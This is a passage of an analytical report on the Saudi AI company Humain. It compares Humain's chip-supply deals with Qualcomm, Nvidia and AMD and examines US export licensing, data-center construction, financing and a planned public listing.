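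No public report up to early December 2026 describes an AI200 delivery to Humain. Yaqoub did not mention one in his interview, which appeared on the same day as the Cirrascale announcement. He cited Adobe's move as evidence that the partnership was producing results, but still described the 200 megawatts as a target. Racks could have arrived without publicity, but that would be unusual for these two companies, which have publicized smaller steps such as a shipment of seven-year-old chips and the opening of an office. The October wording requires Humain to start deploying the AI200 in 2026, so it has until the end of December.

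## Humain's parallel deals with Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia and AMD announced their deals with Humain on 13 May 2025, the same day as Qualcomm's release. Both companies sell GPUs, the chips used for most AI training and much of the inference. As announced, their deals are larger than Qualcomm's. By September 2026, both had recent hardware serving customers, while Humain was still waiting for Qualcomm's AI200.

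### Nvidia

The original plan, according to Nvidia (2025), was to build data centers in Saudi Arabia with a "projected capacity of up to 500 megawatts" and several hundred thousand GPUs over five years. Nvidia gave a precise size only for the first phase, a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips, which were then among its most advanced. It gave no price and did not call the plan an order.

Six months later in Washington, Humain (2025) announced a much larger plan to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years, some of them in the United States. Elon Musk's xAI would be its partner for the first 18,000 GB300 chips, and the two companies would develop a Saudi data center of more than 500 megawatts. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, would run up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in Riyadh. Humain did not explain how much these totals overlap.

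The plan Humain announced in October 2026 is much smaller and more detailed, covering up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs. Humain would first install 14 megawatts of B300 systems, starting by the end of 2026, and then 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of those 70 megawatts would go to an unnamed US customer. The target date for that part is June 2027, and the other 20 megawatts would follow in Humain's own cloud a month or two later. All 70 megawatts still depend on final agreements, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

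Humain has not said whether the 84 megawatts is in addition to its earlier targets. It is about a sixth of the original 500 megawatts, so it may be the part of the old plan that Humain has found buyers for.

Some Nvidia hardware is already in use. At LEAP, Humain launched a cloud service on B300 systems, and Middle East AI News named the Saudi Ministry of Commerce as one of the first customers. The ministry uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Humain said that customers were using more than 90% of the cluster. Without the cluster's size, that figure is weak evidence of demand, since a small cluster is easy to fill. It is also unclear how much of the 18,000-chip GB300 supercomputer is running.

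### AMD

In May 2025, AMD (2025) announced that it and Humain would invest up to $10 billion to deploy 500 megawatts over five years, in data centers from Saudi Arabia to the United States. The figure is 500 megawatts in the main text but "up to 500 megawatts" in the legal notice at the bottom.

That November, the two companies and Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, announced a joint venture to deploy up to 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) by 2030. The first phase would be 100 megawatts and use AMD's MI450 GPUs (AMD, 2025). Humain would lead the venture, with AMD and Cisco as minority shareholders, according to Reuters' *AMD, Cisco, and Saudi’s Humain launch AI joint venture*. Amin told Reuters that Luma AI, a startup that makes video-generation models, had contracted to buy all 100 megawatts. Construction had not yet begun.

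A contract for the whole first phase is a firmer commitment than any made public for Qualcomm's 200 megawatts. But Humain led a $900 million funding round for Luma, Middle East AI News reported, so Luma may be paying Humain partly with Humain's own money. Humain has a similar tie to xAI, in which it invested $3 billion, according to *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (Martin, 2026). These customers are weaker evidence of outside demand than a company without Humain's investment would be.

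On 31 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that systems with its MI355X GPUs were live in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers. AMD gave no figure in megawatts, but its chief executive, Lisa Su, called the installation AMD's largest inference cluster outside the US. Amin said Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during the year. Each MI355X draws up to 1,400 watts, so 13,000 would need up to about 18 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. That is almost 120 times the power of Humain's 1,024 Qualcomm cards.

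The partners now plan to deploy up to 250 megawatts of AMD's MI400 series, which includes the MI450, with the first capacity coming online in the second half of 2027. They did not choose the MI355X for the joint venture's first phase. The August release mentions neither Luma nor the 100-megawatt phase, which may have become part of the 250. AMD still says the plan for a gigawatt by 2030 is on track.

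### The three deals compared

| Supplier | Amount announced | Firmness of the wording | Reported in service | Named customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Up to 500 MW over five years; later up to 600,000 GPUs over three years; up to 84 MW in October 2026 | "Projected" and "plans"; 70 of the 84 MW await final agreements | B300 cloud, size unpublished | Saudi Ministry of Commerce; xAI for planned capacity |
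| AMD | 500 MW over five years; joint venture for up to 1 GW by 2030, including up to 250 MW from 2027 | "Will invest up to" $10 billion; the joint venture "plans to deploy" | MI355X systems, size unpublished; 13,000 GPUs planned for 2026 | Luma AI, for the planned first 100 MW |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW, starting in 2026 | "Is targeting" | 1,024 older AI100 accelerators | Adobe |

The capacity figures in Humain's deals can't be reliably added together because some of them overlap. A simple sum of Nvidia's 500 and 84 megawatts, xAI's 500, AMD's 500, the joint venture's 1,000 and Qualcomm's 200 is about 2.8 gigawatts, close to Humain's overall goal of 3 gigawatts. However, the xAI partnership includes the first phase of the Nvidia plan, the joint venture grew out of the AMD deal, and the 84 megawatts may be part of Nvidia's 500. The deadlines also differ, and Qualcomm's target has none.

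Even without double counting, the sum would measure only electricity, not computing power. Based on the figures for the October plan, a megawatt supports about 430 B300 chips or 300 of the much faster Vera Rubin chips.

### Why Humain buys from several suppliers

In *Qualcomm's AI Hope*, Peers compares Humain to OpenAI, which has also hedged its chip supply by making deals with competing manufacturers. A buyer with several suppliers is less exposed if one is late, and it can bargain over price.

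Amin told Martin that Humain builds data centers to order for hyperscalers, which buy their own GPUs, and also sells inference from models on its own marketplace. Inference customers see the answers, speed and price, but may not care which chip runs the model. Humain can therefore run each model on the cheapest hardware that is fast enough, which gives Qualcomm a chance to supply chips for this business.

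Qualcomm promotes its racks on performance relative to total cost of ownership, which includes the purchase price, electricity and upkeep. There is some independent evidence that its chips use power efficiently. When researchers at the University of California San Diego compared the AI 100 Ultra with Nvidia's A100, Qualcomm's cards did more work per watt on most of the models, though the A100 did better on three, according to The Next Platform's *How Qualcomm Can Compete With Nvidia For Datacenter AI Inference*. But the A100 dates from 2020, and Humain's real alternatives are the B300 and the MI355X.

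The AI200's published figures support a narrower claim, that it has more memory per kilowatt than AMD's MI355X. An AI200 rack uses 140 kilowatts for 56 cards, or 2.5 kilowatts per card, including each card's share of the other equipment. An MI355X has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads 8 terabytes per second. Assuming it uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the AI200 has about twice as much memory per kilowatt but a quarter less bandwidth. For the same power, the AI200 could hold larger models and more conversations, while AMD's chip could generate more tokens per second. The AI200 would then need a lower price to compete, and Qualcomm has not published its price.

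Qualcomm also has competition for the inference work. Su described AMD's installation as an inference cluster. Groq, an American company that specializes in fast inference chips, powers Humain One, Humain's AI operating system for businesses. That leaves Qualcomm with jobs where cost matters more than speed, such as Adobe's captioning. There may be a lot of that work, but Qualcomm has not yet shown that the AI200 does it more cheaply than a GPU.

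### US export licenses

American companies need a license from the US Commerce Department to send their most powerful AI chips to Saudi Arabia. US officials mainly feared that China would obtain the technology through the Gulf, and they had previously opposed direct sales to state-backed AI companies there, according to The American Bazaar.

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized Humain and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explains that "equivalent" refers to computing power. The limit could therefore cover other manufacturers' chips, and Humain would reach it with fewer than 35,000 chips if they were faster than the GB300.

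The 35,000-chip allowance is small compared with Humain's plans. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, estimates that a gigawatt powers roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts. The 18,000 GB300s, the 6,000 B300s in the October plan and Amin's 13,000 AMD GPUs total 37,000, slightly over the allowance, though AMD's chips may each count as less than one GB300 and xAI may have its own license. Even so, Humain will probably need more approvals for the Vera Rubin and MI400 systems due in 2027.

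No later change to the authorization is publicly known. Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department authorizes advanced chip exports to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) lists it as in force, but that entry dates from the day of the announcement. The Nvidia and AMD systems that Humain put into service in 2026 are better evidence, since they suggest that exports went ahead.

The approval requires Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department promised to monitor compliance. It did not publish the requirements, and Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the decision also declined to describe them. Soliman supports the sales because he thinks they will keep the Gulf on American technology and give the US and its partners more computing power to compete with China. But he too wants the department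 to publish its rules on site security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries.

Secrecy matters here because inspectors can count the racks in a building, but the count won't show whether a foreign customer is renting their computing power over the internet. Humain's business is renting out computing power, so the rules on who may be a customer matter at least as much as physical security. The argument about American technology also applies more to chips than to models. Martin notes a Bloomberg report that Humain built an AI platform on M3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

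Neither Qualcomm nor the Commerce Department has said publicly whether Humain's Qualcomm racks need a license or have one, and the Commerce statement does not name Qualcomm. Under thresholds the department adopted in 2023, a chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A score of 4,800 triggers the main control. The AI 100 Ultra is usually listed at 870 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 6,960 for the card but only about 1,740 for each of its four chips. The rule applies to chips, so the AI 100 Ultra falls below the main threshold. It might still need a license under a second test, which starts at 1,600 and also depends on the chip's area.

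The newer AI200 is more likely to need an export license. If it counts toward Humain's allowance, the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, each Qualcomm rack would reduce the number of Nvidia and AMD GPUs that Humain could import.

### Humain's capacity to build

Humain has not published how much data-center power it has in operation, but its known chip deployments suggest tens of megawatts. Its goal is 3 gigawatts by 2030, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), so Humain has probably built no more than a few percent of that capacity.

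Several sites are at early stages:

- At Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea, Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). It should open in phases from late 2027.
- In Riyadh, Humain was still seeking a contractor in October 2026 for a 100-megawatt site that it could later double (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).
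- Humain has also chosen an infrastructure contractor for a 6-gigawatt campus, twice its entire goal for 2030 (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026).

Humain has not publicly assigned any of these sites to Qualcomm's racks.

Amin told Martin that the industry spends $11 million to $12 million per megawatt on data centers, or $33 billion to $36 billion for 3 gigawatts. This figure probably excludes the AI chips. MEED estimates that building the Riyadh site would cost about $10 million per megawatt, whereas the AMD deal, which includes chips, comes to as much as $20 million per megawatt. Hyperscalers would pay for their own GPUs, but Humain would have to pay for the chips in its own cloud, including any from Qualcomm.

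Humain wants outside investors and lenders to provide 70% of its financing, and Amin said in September that the investment firm Blackstone had committed $3 billion. On 1 November, Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, leaving the PIF with 51%, and agreed to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026. A week later, Humain signed two loan agreements with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, together worth up to $667 million, Nexithon Technologies reported. The smaller loan, for up to $293 million, is for GPUs with a load of about 25 megawatts. The larger is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. Neither side has disclosed how much Humain has drawn.

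Humain may find it harder to secure customers than electricity. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, warned that the company could struggle to sign customers and sequence its projects. But Amin said that all his capacity "is sold before it's deployed". Both could be right, because Amin also said he was matching the pace of construction to signed demand. Oxagon's first customer, the Dutch cloud company Nebius, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

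The infrastructure fund expects customers to have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity, or to be in advanced talks, when the financing closes. If Humain used this financing for the full 200 megawatts of Qualcomm racks, it would need customers for about 100 megawatts. Adobe is the only customer it has named for Qualcomm's hardware.

Humain is also preparing to sell shares to the public. *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (Martin, 2026) reports that Amin advertised in September for a team to work on a listing. Humain may list on both the Saudi exchange and Nasdaq, according to *HUMAIN Begins Early IPO Preparation for Saudi & Nasdaq Listings* (CairoScene, 2026), but it had not announced a date or size for the sale, according to *From launch to IPO* (Arab News, 2026). Investors would normally expect a prospectus to give Humain's operating capacity and main supply contracts, which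 could show whether it has placed a firm order with Qualcomm.
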